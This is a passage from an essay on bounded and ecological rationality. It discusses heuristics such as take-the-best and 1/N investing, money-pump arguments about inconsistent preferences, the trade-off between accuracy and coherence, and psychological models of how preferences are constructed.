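| 16 | 25 | 6.25 |

With fewer than four trips, she does better to ignore them and assume 35 minutes. This advantage depends on 35 being a good guess, not on saving effort, since averaging two numbers is easy. If the true average were 60 minutes, assuming 35 would give a squared error of 625, and she should trust even a single trip instead.

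The same reasoning applies to the football cues. Multiple regression, the standard statistical way to find the best weights, has to estimate a weight for every cue while allowing for how the cues overlap. With only a few matches to learn from, these estimates depend heavily on chance. In the table, the last result was right once and wrong twice, a validity of 1/3, which is worse than guessing, but two more matches could raise it to 3/5. For take-the-best, she needs only the order of the cues, which introduces some bias but greatly reduces variance.

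Gigerenzer calls it a less-is-more effect when someone predicts more accurately with only part of the information that a rival method uses. He cites Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim's study of how managers judge which customers will buy again. Experienced managers assumed that anyone who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. This rule predicted later purchases better than a standard statistical model that used the same fact and several others. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) think the rule probably has a high bias, but it requires a manager to estimate only one number.

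Ignorance can also help by providing a clue. If a person has heard of only one of two German cities, she can guess that it is the larger, because people hear more about large cities. Todd and Gigerenzer report that over 90% of participants in their experiments chose in line with this rule. Suppose the rule is right 80% of the time, and that when she knows both cities, her other knowledge is right 60% of the time. If she has heard of 50 cities out of 100, she will answer about 68% of all possible pairs correctly, counting coin flips when she knows neither. If she has heard of all 100, she will get only 60%. But she would lose nothing by learning the other 50 names if she remembered which 50 she already knew. So a person can lose a useful clue by learning more, but this is no reason to discard the clues she has.

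### Two tests on real data

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression in 20 environments. The tasks included predicting house prices, how long mammals sleep, and which high schools have more drop-outs. Each environment had 3 to 18 cues, and the researchers turned each cue into a yes-or-no value by splitting it at the median. They also tested tallying and Minimalist, a heuristic that works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order.

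Todd and Gigerenzer report that, on cases not used to train the methods, take-the-best was more accurate than each of the other three by at least two percentage points on average. It used only about a third of the cues, while regression and tallying used all of them.

Two points is a small lead, and it depends on the amount of training data. Parpart and colleagues repeated the house-price test, which has 22 houses, 10 cues and 231 possible pairs. Take-the-best won when both methods were trained on 20 pairs, but regression won when they were trained on 100, as we should expect if the lead comes from lower variance. Ordinary regression is also a fairly weak benchmark because it has no protection against overfitting (treating chance patterns in the data as real).

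The competing methods in the second test were stronger. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for showing how to divide money between investments to get the best trade-off between expected return and risk. *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2011) reports that he divided his own retirement savings equally. This is called the 1/N rule, because each of N investments gets 1/N of the money.

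DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Each model had ten years of data from which to choose a portfolio for the next month, after which the researchers moved the ten-year window forward by a month and repeated the process. They used three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe investment's, divided by how much it varies
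- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the safe return that an investor would find just as good
- turnover, which is how much buying and selling the strategy requires.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three.

The problem was estimation error. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives the example of two investments that both return 8% a year on average, with the same risk and a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. But if an investor mistakenly estimates the first return at 9% and follows the optimising model, she will put 635% of her money into the first investment and bet 535% against the second. For typical US shares, the researchers calculated that an investor would need more than 3,000 months of data before Markowitz's basic model could be expected to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

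DeMiguel and colleagues say they use 1/N as a benchmark and are not recommending it. Their result also doesn't show that equal shares are best for every set of investments. Many of the assets in their data sets were portfolios, such as whole industries, so they were already diversified and fairly similar in risk. The result therefore doesn't support splitting savings equally between, for example, a government bond and a friend's restaurant.

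### Small worlds, large worlds and free computation

An investor with perfect estimates would do best with Markowitz's model. Gigerenzer thinks this is typical of ideal rationality. He takes the point from Leonard Savage, whose theory of expected utility he describes as limited to "small worlds". In a small world, the agent can list every state the world might be in and every consequence of her actions. Gigerenzer also assumes that she knows the probabilities, as in a lottery. The economist Ken Binmore calls any other situation a large world.

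Savage gave playing chess and planning a picnic as examples of problems beyond his theory. Chess is beyond it because there are too many possible games for anyone to check, though an unbounded agent could check them all. A picnic involves few things, but planning one is beyond the theory because nobody can list everything that might happen, and faster calculation would not complete the list.

A defender of ideal rationality can reply that an unbounded agent could consider far more possibilities than we can and give each a probability. This seems right, but the agent would still have to start with some set of probabilities. If these fit the world badly, a simple rule that happens to fit it well could predict better until the agent had seen enough data.

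The ecological standard differs most from resource-rationality on this point. Gigerenzer and Brighton wrote in 2009, in a passage that Parpart and colleagues quote, that with a less-is-more effect complex strategies bring no gain "even if direct costs and opportunity costs were zero". The usual view is that people who use heuristics trade accuracy for less effort. A faster computer would remove the resource-rational reason for taking a shortcut, but it would not help the person who has tried her commute only once, because she lacks data.

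The two standards can still recommend the same rule. In Lieder and Griffiths's formula, we can set the penalty for thinking to zero and look for the heuristic with the highest expected utility in the true environment. For someone who knows about only one trip, assuming 35 minutes would still be better than assuming the next trip will take as long as that one.

Todd and Gigerenzer also object that working out exactly when to stop searching could take more knowledge and computation than solving the original problem. Icard's reply to the intractability objection applies here too, because the formula is meant for an observer to use, not the person deciding.

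### Which environment counts, and what happens when it changes

A rule's score depends on the cases we test it on, so someone has to choose them. The psychologist David Over raised a version of this problem in a review of the group's 1999 book. He thought it odd to test our heuristics on the sizes of German cities if evolution fitted them to our ancestors' environments.

Todd and colleagues answer that the structure of the information matters, not its topic. Take-the-best suits any environment where a few cues are much more valid than the rest, and the researchers think our ancestors often faced such environments. They also say ecological rationality covers present-day decisions, whether or not these affect survival.

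This explains how an old rule could work on a new problem, but not which set of cases we should use to judge the rule. Suppose recent goals correctly predict the winner 80% of the time in professional football and 40% of the time in school football. A person who uses recent goals to predict a professional match is relying on a good cue if her environment is professional football. If her environment is all football, with equal numbers of professional and school matches, the cue is right only 60% of the time and another might be better. Our verdict on the same prediction, made for the same reason, therefore depends on which matches we count as her environment.

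When people design a rule for a purpose, the purpose usually determines which environment to judge it in. A hospital can test its three questions on the kind of patients it admits. Choosing the environment is harder when we want to judge a person's thinking in general. Resource-rationality has the same difficulty, since its formula also contains an environment. Lieder and Griffiths's version based on the information a person has is fairer to her, but it could count a rule as rational even though the rule keeps failing.

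Environments also change. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay point out in *Blame the Norm. On the Challenge of Ecological Rationality* that heuristics go wrong when people apply them in environments unlike those they evolved for. Todd and colleagues emphasise the opposite risk, that a complicated method tuned to old cases will do badly on new ones. Both can happen. If roadworks lengthen the average commute from 30 to 45 minutes, assuming 35 gives an error of 100, while averaging four trips from before the roadworks gives 250. But if a new road had cut the commute to 15 minutes, the old trips would still give 250 and the fixed assumption 400. In either case, four new trips would give an error of only 25, if she notices the change and collects them.

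*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) provides some evidence on how 1/N copes with change. It repeats the investment comparison with data up to 2023, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again, no strategy beat 1/N on every data set and measure, but more strategies beat it in particular cases than in the original study. An investor who cared mainly about the Sharpe ratio could have done much better on some of the data. On one set of 24 assets, a model that moderates its estimates had a Sharpe ratio of 0.46, against 0.19 for 1/N, though its certainty-equivalent return was lower.

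### Whether better full-information models win

Take-the-best beat ordinary regression, but statisticians have long known how to protect regression from overfitting. A common method, ridge regression, adds a penalty for large weights. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing the data, that the weights are probably close to zero. The stronger this assumption, called a prior, the less the weights respond to the data.

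Parpart and colleagues used this to connect regression and heuristics mathematically. Their first model assumes we already know which direction each cue points. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink and become more equal. Only their relative sizes matter when we choose between two options, so in the limit the model is the same as tallying. In their second model, the prior suppresses information about how the cues overlap, and with a suitable decision rule the limit is take-the-best. Each heuristic therefore results from a prior so strong that no amount of data could change it in the relevant respect.

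Parpart and colleagues then tested models with priors of every strength on Czerlinski and colleagues' 20 data sets. The models learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, with 1,000 random splits of the data for each. On every data set, a prior of intermediate strength did better than either extreme. They conclude that the best method uses all the relevant information but gives it the right amount of influence.

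The commute example shows why. With four trips, both methods had an error of 25. If the person takes the midpoint between her average and 35 minutes, she halves the error to 12.5. With one trip, she should give the trip a weight of only a fifth, which brings the error down to 20. But to find the right weight, she needs to know roughly how accurate the 35-minute assumption is. If she gave her single trip a weight of one half, the error would be 31.25, which is worse than the 25 she would get by ignoring the trip and assuming 35 minutes.

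I think this refutes the claim that ignoring information is ever the best possible method, at least for prediction. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that ignoring information can beat the methods a person actually has. Parpart and colleagues' guarantee applies to a model with the right prior, and in a large world nobody can be sure of having one. Several of the 14 investment models also used priors or similar protections, and they didn't consistently beat 1/N.

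Parpart and colleagues also acknowledge that the intermediate models may take too much computation for a brain. People might then use heuristics as approximations that need less computation, which would be a resource-rational explanation after all. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) describes a possible middle ground, in which people make roughly Bayesian inferences from simple counts. In a task where participants had to work out which components of a system caused others to activate, a model of this kind matched their judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics.

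Models can also keep variance down without being simple. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli, Gigerenzer and colleagues review models with more adjustable parameters than data points, some of which are surprisingly robust to noise. They conclude that simplifying assumptions improve predictions when they are reliable and harm them when they are wrong.

### Whether the old norms survive

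Boudry and colleagues accept most of the findings about heuristics but deny that they count against logic and probability theory. They imagine an engineer who builds robots to survive on a distant planet. She may give them very simple rules that work without the robots understanding why. But she would use statistics to choose the rules, and we would use it to explain their success. Boudry and colleagues think natural selection has given us our heuristics, much as the engineer gives the robots their rules.

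The group's own methods support them on this point, because the division of error into bias and variance is a theorem of statistics and the result about non-compensatory weights is ordinary mathematics. Gigerenzer and Sturm say that their arguments leave the standard norms untouched in some domains. In a later paper, Gigerenzer goes further and conjectures that the axioms of choice have no authority outside small worlds.

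These positions are closer than they sound. A researcher can use probability theory to show that take-the-best predicts better than regression without implying that the person who uses it should have coherent probabilities. The programme instead undermines the advice that she should always gather and weigh all the evidence. But the researcher can compare rules this way only by knowing which answers were right. A football match has a winner, but nothing comparable shows whether pay should have counted for more than a short commute.

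## Whether inconsistent preferences are a fault in themselves

No result will ever show whether a person was right to prefer one job to another, but we can still check whether her preferences are consistent. Defenders of ideal rationality think circular preferences alone are grounds for criticism, because someone who has them could pay for a series of trades and end up with what she already had.

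### The money-pump argument

The person with three job offers prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a dean offering contracts to someone with preferences like hers. She holds contract A and accepts the dean's offer to swap it for C for $20, because she prefers C. She then pays $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now holds the contract she started with, has lost $60, and would still pay to swap A for C.

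To conclude that her preferences are irrational, we need several premises:

- Her preferences form a cycle and stay the same throughout.
- She prefers each job by enough to pay a small fee for it.
- She accepts every trade that gives her something she prefers.
- She takes each offer by itself, without foreseeing the next one.
- Someone is there to make the offers.
- If she pays for what she could have kept for free, the fault lies in her preferences and not just in how she acted on them.

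Denying that she would pay doesn't help much. If she really prefers C to A, there should be some fee, perhaps only a cent, that she would pay to get C, and the argument works even with a fee that small.

Foresight is a better defence. If she knows the dean's plan, she can work backwards from the last offer, where she would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would leave her with A and $60 less, but she would rather have C and $20 less. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends up with C, which she thinks is worth the $20. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, agree that this blocks the standard argument. They also think that losing money to someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that you are irrational.

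But they found a set of offers that works on someone who looks ahead. She again starts with A, and she knows that the dean will make up to three offers and stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

If she reached the last offer, she would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So at the start she is choosing between B and A with $20 less. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays to keep a contract she already holds. An earlier pump of this kind worked only if she would still trust her own judgement after making an irrational choice. The new one doesn't need this assumption, because every choice she would make ends the trading.

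She could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to it. Gustafsson rejects this because he thinks only the options still open to her should affect her choice. Someone who values keeping to a plan won't accept that premise. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, show that behaviour can break all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps, so a person doesn't need coherent preferences to be safe from them. However, Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, describes such objections as letting her avoid exploitation without resolving the irrationality behind it.

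The dean doesn't have to be greedy for this to work. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2014) replaces the exploiter with a kindly trader who only wants people to get what they want, and the customer ends up just as much worse off. But she still has to meet someone who makes the right offers in the right order. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that this ever happens, and that it would cost her $60. Her expected loss is 6 cents, so by the resource-rational standard she shouldn't spend a weekend working out how to rank the jobs just to avoid it. Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on these odds, because it requires only a possible situation in which she would pay.

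A more likely problem is that someone else can decide which job she takes. If she compares any two of the jobs and then compares the winner with the third, she ends up with the third. A recruiter can therefore steer her to any of them by choosing the order, without charging her anything. But it is hard to say that this leaves her worse off, because she has no overall ranking that puts another job higher.

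### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two ways of assessing a judgement. Coherence is how well a person's judgements fit together, and correspondence is how well a judgement fits the facts.

Coherent beliefs can be less accurate than incoherent ones. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) compares two people. The first is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does. Her beliefs are coherent but disastrously wrong. The second is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it doesn't. Her beliefs are incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but they are much closer to the truth. The South African government acted on a belief like the first person's, and one estimate puts the resulting deaths at about 330,000.

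Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, complains that later writers have used both terms too loosely. Some call it incoherent to refuse to trade one attribute against another, although a person can refuse consistently. Others use "correspondence" for speed, reproductive success and other goods besides accuracy. He suggests distinguishing instead between rule-based rationality (following norms such as the axioms of choice) and goal-based rationality (achieving one's goals).

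A preference for job A can't be true or false, so Hammond's correspondence criterion doesn't apply to it, but we can ask whether the preference helps the person get what she wants. To answer that, we need to know her goals, and her difficulty is that she hasn't settled how much pay, interest and a short commute matter to her. Polonioli acknowledges that psychologists don't have a clear enough notion of a goal.

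### Looking for the costs

Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and similar arguments, none of which showed a real person repeatedly losing money through a cycle of preferences. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look, a study in which people bet more on two things both happening than on one of them alone. They stress that this is not evidence that incoherence is harmless, because hardly anyone had measured the harm.

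The best evidence comes from preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she rejected. In a well-known pair, the safer bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier bet offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average they pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet but ask more for the riskier one. If one of these people prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier at $5, a trader can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one and buy that back for $3, leaving her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

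Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made participants go through with losing trades like these whenever their choices and prices conflicted. Arkes and colleagues report that reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two such trades. In a group with no trade limit, they fell from 55 to 1 after three. Three other teams ran similar experiments. In one, the reversal rate fell from 33% to under 5% after nine rounds. In another, people reversed their preferences as often as before but lost less each time.

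Arkes and colleagues conclude that people quickly learn to avoid incoherence when it harms them. That may be too optimistic about life outside the laboratory. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that people rarely meet such an obvious money pump except in confidence tricks. They think people protect themselves from these tricks with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by making their preferences consistent. In their experiment, participants traded in repeated markets where nobody exploited their inconsistencies, and preference reversals did not decline. People may keep such preferences because they do little harm, or because nothing draws attention to the harm.

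Inconsistency can also harm other people. Arkes and colleagues describe a study in which judges and other legal professionals read rape cases with DNA evidence. When the evidence was given as conditional probabilities, 45% of them found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% when the same evidence was given as numbers of people. A defendant could reasonably object to this difference even if it did not harm the judge.

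### Consistency and wealth

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) looked for a connection between how consistent people's choices are and how they fare over many years. In its online experiment, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. The rate for trading points in one account for points in the other changed from choice to choice. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and one of the two accounts at random, and the participant was paid for the points in that account.

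Choi and colleagues then checked whether any utility function could fit all 25 choices. A person contradicts herself if, for example, she picks one division when a second was cheaper, and later picks the second when the first was cheaper. They scored each person by how much her budgets would have to shrink to remove all such contradictions. The average score was 0.881, which means the budgets would have to shrink by about 12%.

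The main analysis of 517 households used the score of whoever was most involved in the finances. Households where that person scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation, age and family. Also allowing for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan made little difference.

This correlation doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer. Someone may contradict herself because she miscalculates or loses concentration, and the same difficulties could lead her to choose a bad mortgage. Choi and colleagues interpret the score roughly this way, as a sign of general decision-making ability. If they are right, we couldn't make people richer just by teaching them to answer consistently. Wealth might also affect consistency, for example if money worries make it harder to concentrate. To find out whether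 inconsistency itself makes people poorer, researchers would have to change how consistent people are and see what happens to their finances.

The score from an experiment like this also couldn't detect the cycle in the choices of the person with three jobs. With only two accounts, any choices that no utility function fits must include two that directly contradict each other, and her cycle contains no such pair. Someone who always puts every point in the same account also gets a perfect score, even though she often pays more for the same chance of winning.

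Arkes and colleagues cite two studies with contrary results. Among 125 academics, nearly all economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with the accuracy of those beliefs. In an experiment with more than 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who didn't. These results are also correlational, so they can't show that inconsistency helps, but they weaken the case for treating consistency as a general sign of good judgement.

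### Sensible rules, inconsistent choices

Arkes and colleagues also argue that good rules can produce inconsistent choices. In an example they take from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two, so his preference between an apple and nothing reverses.

Another example is a model of an animal that has to find food without being eaten. It uses one unit of energy in each period and dies if it runs out. Patch A has no predators and yields two units half the time. Patches B and C yield two units 55% and 75% of the time, but both carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from a predator. Over a wide range of energy reserves, the animal survives best by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C. An animal that can switch to C when its reserves run low can stay in A until then. If it can only switch to B, it needs to start building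 up its reserves earlier.

A defender of coherence can reply, as John Broome did to Temkin, that the options need fuller descriptions. Taking the last apple is rude, so it isn't the same option as taking one of two apples. The animal is choosing between whole plans, such as staying in A with C as a fallback, and we can rank these consistently by its chance of survival under each. But if we can redescribe options whenever we like, no choices will ever be inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Applying his rule requires a view about what is worth caring about. Sen similarly concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking at the person's aims and values.

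*Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) gives an example of inconsistent choices that can't be explained away by redescribing the options. A shopper prefers item a to item b, and b to c. She has a long catalogue and little time, so she looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. If the catalogue starts with c and ends with b, she takes b, although a is somewhere inside. If it starts with a and ends with c, she takes a, although b is inside. She doesn't care about the order of the pages, so her choices really do conflict, even though her preferences are consistent. She has left most of the catalogue unread, and whether that was a mistake depends on what she missed and how long it would have taken to find it.

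Arkes and colleagues add that conflicting goals can make coherence impossible, as when a doctor orders a test that he thinks will do more harm than good because he fears a lawsuit. This argument is weaker, because a doctor who always gives the same relative weight to his patients' interests and his legal risk doesn't violate any of the axioms, even if we object to what he does.

### Accuracy against coherence

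The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that people with limited time and mental capacity often have to accept some incoherence to make better judgements and decisions. One of his examples is a buyer comparing three cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

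A buyer who always takes the cheaper car will never have cyclic preferences, but she will give up any amount of safety to save a dollar. Thorstad thinks she would do better to ignore price differences under $1,000 and choose by safety when prices are that close. She would then prefer car A to car B and B to C, because the prices in each pair differ by less than $1,000 and the first car is safer. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so she would prefer C to A.

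How much harm the cycle does depends on how much she values safety. If each star is worth $600 to her, A is better than B, and both are better than C. She gets two of the three comparisons right with the $1,000 threshold, and none by always taking the cheaper car. If a star is worth only $200, the cheaper car is always the right choice, and she gets only one comparison right with the threshold. If she has a consistent ranking to get right, a cycle guarantees at least one mistake, but she may make more mistakes with a rule that never produces a cycle.

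If she knew what a star was worth to her, she could add it to the calculation and avoid the cycle. That is easy with two attributes but much harder with twenty, and Thorstad thinks it is often impractical for people to consider everything relevant.

He also thinks people need several methods, because none works well everywhere, and different methods can give different answers. For example, a shopper compares two cereals carefully and then buys the better one out of habit. Over time its maker shrinks the box and raises the price. When she compares them again she switches, although neither cereal has changed since the week before. She could have stayed consistent by never reconsidering, but she would have kept buying the worse one. These examples show how the trade-off can arise, though not how often it does.

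### Getting closer to coherence

A person with many beliefs couldn't check them all for consistency anyway. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 people, or 3,000 in total. Checking all 4,498,500 pairs at one second each would take about 156 eight-hour days. (They put it at over six years, apparently an arithmetical slip.) Checking pairs would also miss some inconsistencies. Any two of the three job preferences are consistent with each other, and the cycle only appears when we look at all three. There are about 4.5 billion ways to pick three beliefs out of 3,000, and checking those at the same rate would take more than 400 years.

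Nobody can have a duty to remove every contradiction from her preferences, but a person could still have reason to fix the ones she notices. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have made this idea precise for degrees of belief. They measure how incoherent a person is by the distance between her degrees of belief and the nearest coherent ones.

Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. These add up to 1.2, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows the effect of moving halfway to that pair or all the way. The last column assumes that a bookmaker sells her a bet on each outcome that pays $1 if it wins, at the price she thinks fair.

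| Rain, no rain | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.50 | 0.340 | 0.740 | 20 cents |
| 0.65, 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.725 | 10 cents |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 | None |

She becomes more accurate whether or not it rains, and she loses less to the bookmaker. Staffel's results show that, for many ways of measuring error and distance, moving straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs always makes a person more accurate. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks Staffel's argument for the value of such a move needs only a small change. The direction matters, though, because beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 are also coherent but would be much less accurate if it rained.

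De Bona and Staffel published this work before Thorstad's paper, and Thorstad accepts the results. He replies that the results compare sets of beliefs and leave out how a person forms those beliefs. To avoid contradictions, a person may have to switch to a simpler way of thinking that makes her less accurate. Both points can be true. If she notices that two of her beliefs conflict, she can gain by adjusting them, but it doesn't follow that she should choose her methods of reasoning to avoid every conflict. Babic raises the separate problem that learning from evidence can make an incoherent person even less coherent. He concludes that luck has too much influence on which of two incoherent people counts as more rational.

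The guarantee of greater accuracy also doesn't extend to preferences. It holds for beliefs about rain because tomorrow will be either wet or dry. The person with three job offers would be equally safe from the dean whether she gave up her preference for C over A or her preference for A over B.

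## How limited processing shapes what people value

The person with three job offers could break her cycle by dropping her weakest preference, but only if she can tell how strong each one is. Many psychologists think people often can't, because the strength isn't stored anywhere. On this view, people work out how much they value something when the question comes up, using whatever comes to mind, so a different question can produce a different answer. Psychologists call such preferences "constructed."

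Preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other, fit this view. They also fit a simpler explanation, in which each bet has one value to her but she misreads it differently when choosing and when pricing it. She would then still have values to restate in a consistent form, but if no such values exist, it is less clear what a restatement should be faithful to.

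### Ranking against a few memories

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, propose that people have no inner scale for money or anything else. On their account, a person values a sum of money in three steps:

1. She brings a few other sums to mind, some from her present situation and some from further back.
2. She compares the new sum with each of them, noticing only which is larger.
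3. She takes the share of remembered sums that it beats as its value.

Suppose a person has to choose between $25 for certain and a 50% chance of $55, which is worth $27.50 on average. She has spent the week dealing with small sums. Four in five were under $20, and the rest were between $20 and $100. Five of them come to mind: $4, $9, $12, $17 and $70. Both $25 and $55 are larger than four of the five, so she values each at 0.8. If she multiplies the prize's value by the chance of winning it, the gamble is worth only 0.4 to her, and she takes the $25.

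Now suppose four in five of the week's sums were between $20 and $100, and she remembers $15, $35, $50, $70 and $90. The $25 beats one of these and scores 0.2. The $55 beats three and scores 0.6, so the gamble scores 0.3. She takes the gamble, even though $25 buys the same things as before.

Her answer can also change within a week. If she had remembered $10, $18, $40, $65 and $80 instead, the $25 would have scored 0.4, and she would have taken it.

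The same rule could explain why an extra $10 seems to matter less when added to a large sum. Most people deal with small sums more often than large ones, so going from $10 to $20 passes many remembered sums, while going from $1,010 to $1,020 passes hardly any. Economists usually explain this effect with a utility function that flattens as wealth grows, but Stewart and colleagues derive the same curve without assuming such a function. According to *Decision by Sampling (DbS)*, a summary of the theory, preferences emerge from the events people have sampled and the comparisons they make, not from stable underlying values.

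### Using more signals for common sums

Efficient coding theories assume instead that $25 has a definite worth to the person, which her brain has to register. The brain has a limited range of signals, so it does best to use most of them for the amounts she encounters most often. It then estimates the amount from the signal.

Suppose her brain has ten signals for sums up to $100, and each signal covers an equal share of the sums she has met that week. If the sums are evenly spread within each range, the same two weeks give these results:

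| | After mostly small sums | After mostly large sums |
|---|---|---|
| Signals for $0 to $20 | 8, each covering $2.50 | 2, each covering $10 |
| Signals for $20 to $100 | 2, each covering $40 | 8, each covering $10 |
| Best estimate of $25 | $40 | $25 |
| Best estimate of $55 | $40 | $55 |
| Half the estimate of $55 | $20 | $27.50 |
| Choice | The certain $25 | The gamble |

After the week of small sums, $25 and $55 produce the same signal, which covers everything from $20 to $60. She still knows that $55 is more than $25. The signals represent her rough sense of their size, which she relies on when she decides quickly.

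Both theories predict that she will take the certain $25 after the first week and gamble after the second. But according to one, she wants as much money as possible and misjudges the amounts, while according to the other, she values the sums only by their rank.

In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Frydman and Jin (2020) tested efficient coding in two preregistered experiments by varying how often participants saw different payoffs. In the first, participants' willingness to gamble was more sensitive to the payoffs they saw more often. In a follow-up task where they earned money for saying which of two numbers was larger, they were also faster and more accurate with numbers they had seen more often. In the second experiment, large payoffs were made more common, and participants perceived the prize more accurately and took more risks, as in the example. Frydman and Jin later found a similar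 effect for probabilities in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*.

The number task is the most useful part of this evidence because it has right answers. A person's tastes can't explain why she is slow to see which of two numbers is larger. But the task doesn't rule out decision by sampling. If she has seen many numbers in a range, she is more likely to remember one that falls between the two she is comparing, which would help her tell them apart.

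### Noisy numbers and small gambles

Many people turn down small bets that are slightly in their favour. A utility function that flattens as wealth grows can explain this only if it flattens very quickly. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that a person with such a function would also refuse extremely favourable bets whenever the possible loss was moderately large, which seems absurd.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, offer another explanation. They assume that a person's impression of a sum X is random, centred on the logarithm of X, with a standard deviation ν. Using the logarithm means that she registers ratios, so $10 and $20 are as easy to tell apart as $100 and $200. She also has a sense of how much such sums usually vary, with a standard deviation σ on the same scale. Since her impression is unreliable, she moves it towards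 a typical sum and keeps only a fraction of the difference:

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

Now offer her a choice between a sum C for certain and a probability p of winning X. She estimates both amounts, multiplies her estimate of X by p, and takes the gamble if the result is larger than her estimate of C. She will accept it half the time when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

If she perceived sums perfectly, β would be 1, and she would need an even chance at a prize twice as large as the certain sum. If β is 0.8, a prize twice as large seems only 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as large, so she needs one 2^1.25 = 2.38 times as large. This ratio is the same whether the certain sum is $1 or $20, and it doesn't imply absurd caution about large bets. She is trying to get as much money as she can on average, though she looks afraid of risk. With impressions this noisy, no other rule would do better.

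Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University, who each made several hundred choices. Each choice was between a guaranteed sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a prize one to four times as large. The researchers used awkward amounts to discourage exact calculation, and repeated each choice several times in random order. How often students gambled depended mainly on the ratio of the prize to the guaranteed sum, as the model predicts, though less so when the guaranteed sum was $31.40. For 19 of the 20 students, the data favoured a model that used only this ratio over one that allowed a separate pattern for each guaranteed sum.

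Students whose choices were more random also tended to be more risk-averse. The model predicts this because greater noise causes both. Standard theories treat randomness and attitude to risk as separate, so they don't predict it. The sample was only twenty students, but Khaw and colleagues report that Garcia and colleagues replicated this result. Garcia and colleagues also found that people who were less precise at judging which of two groups had more items were more risk-averse. Other researchers have found that people gamble less when they have to keep something else in mind, which is hard to explain if their caution is a settled taste.

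The model can also explain some of the inconsistencies that defenders of coherence object to. Suppose one person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. A second person receives $2,000 and must either give back $500 or take an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both are choosing between a total of $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. In an experiment of this form by Kahneman and Tversky, most people took the certain option in the first case and gambled in the second. In Khaw and colleagues' model, $1,000 seems less than twice as large as $500, so the gamble looks worse than the certain option when the amounts are gains and better when they are losses. Someone with a single, consistent aim can therefore make inconsistent choices.

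But Khaw and colleagues assumed that aim from the start. A person with a β of 0.8 behaves exactly like someone who calculates perfectly and gives a sum X a utility of X^0.8, if we look only at which option she chooses more often. The evidence that noise causes her caution comes from how random her choices are and how this varies between people. It is also easier to identify what she is misreading when an experiment involves only money.

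### Why extreme outcomes come to mind

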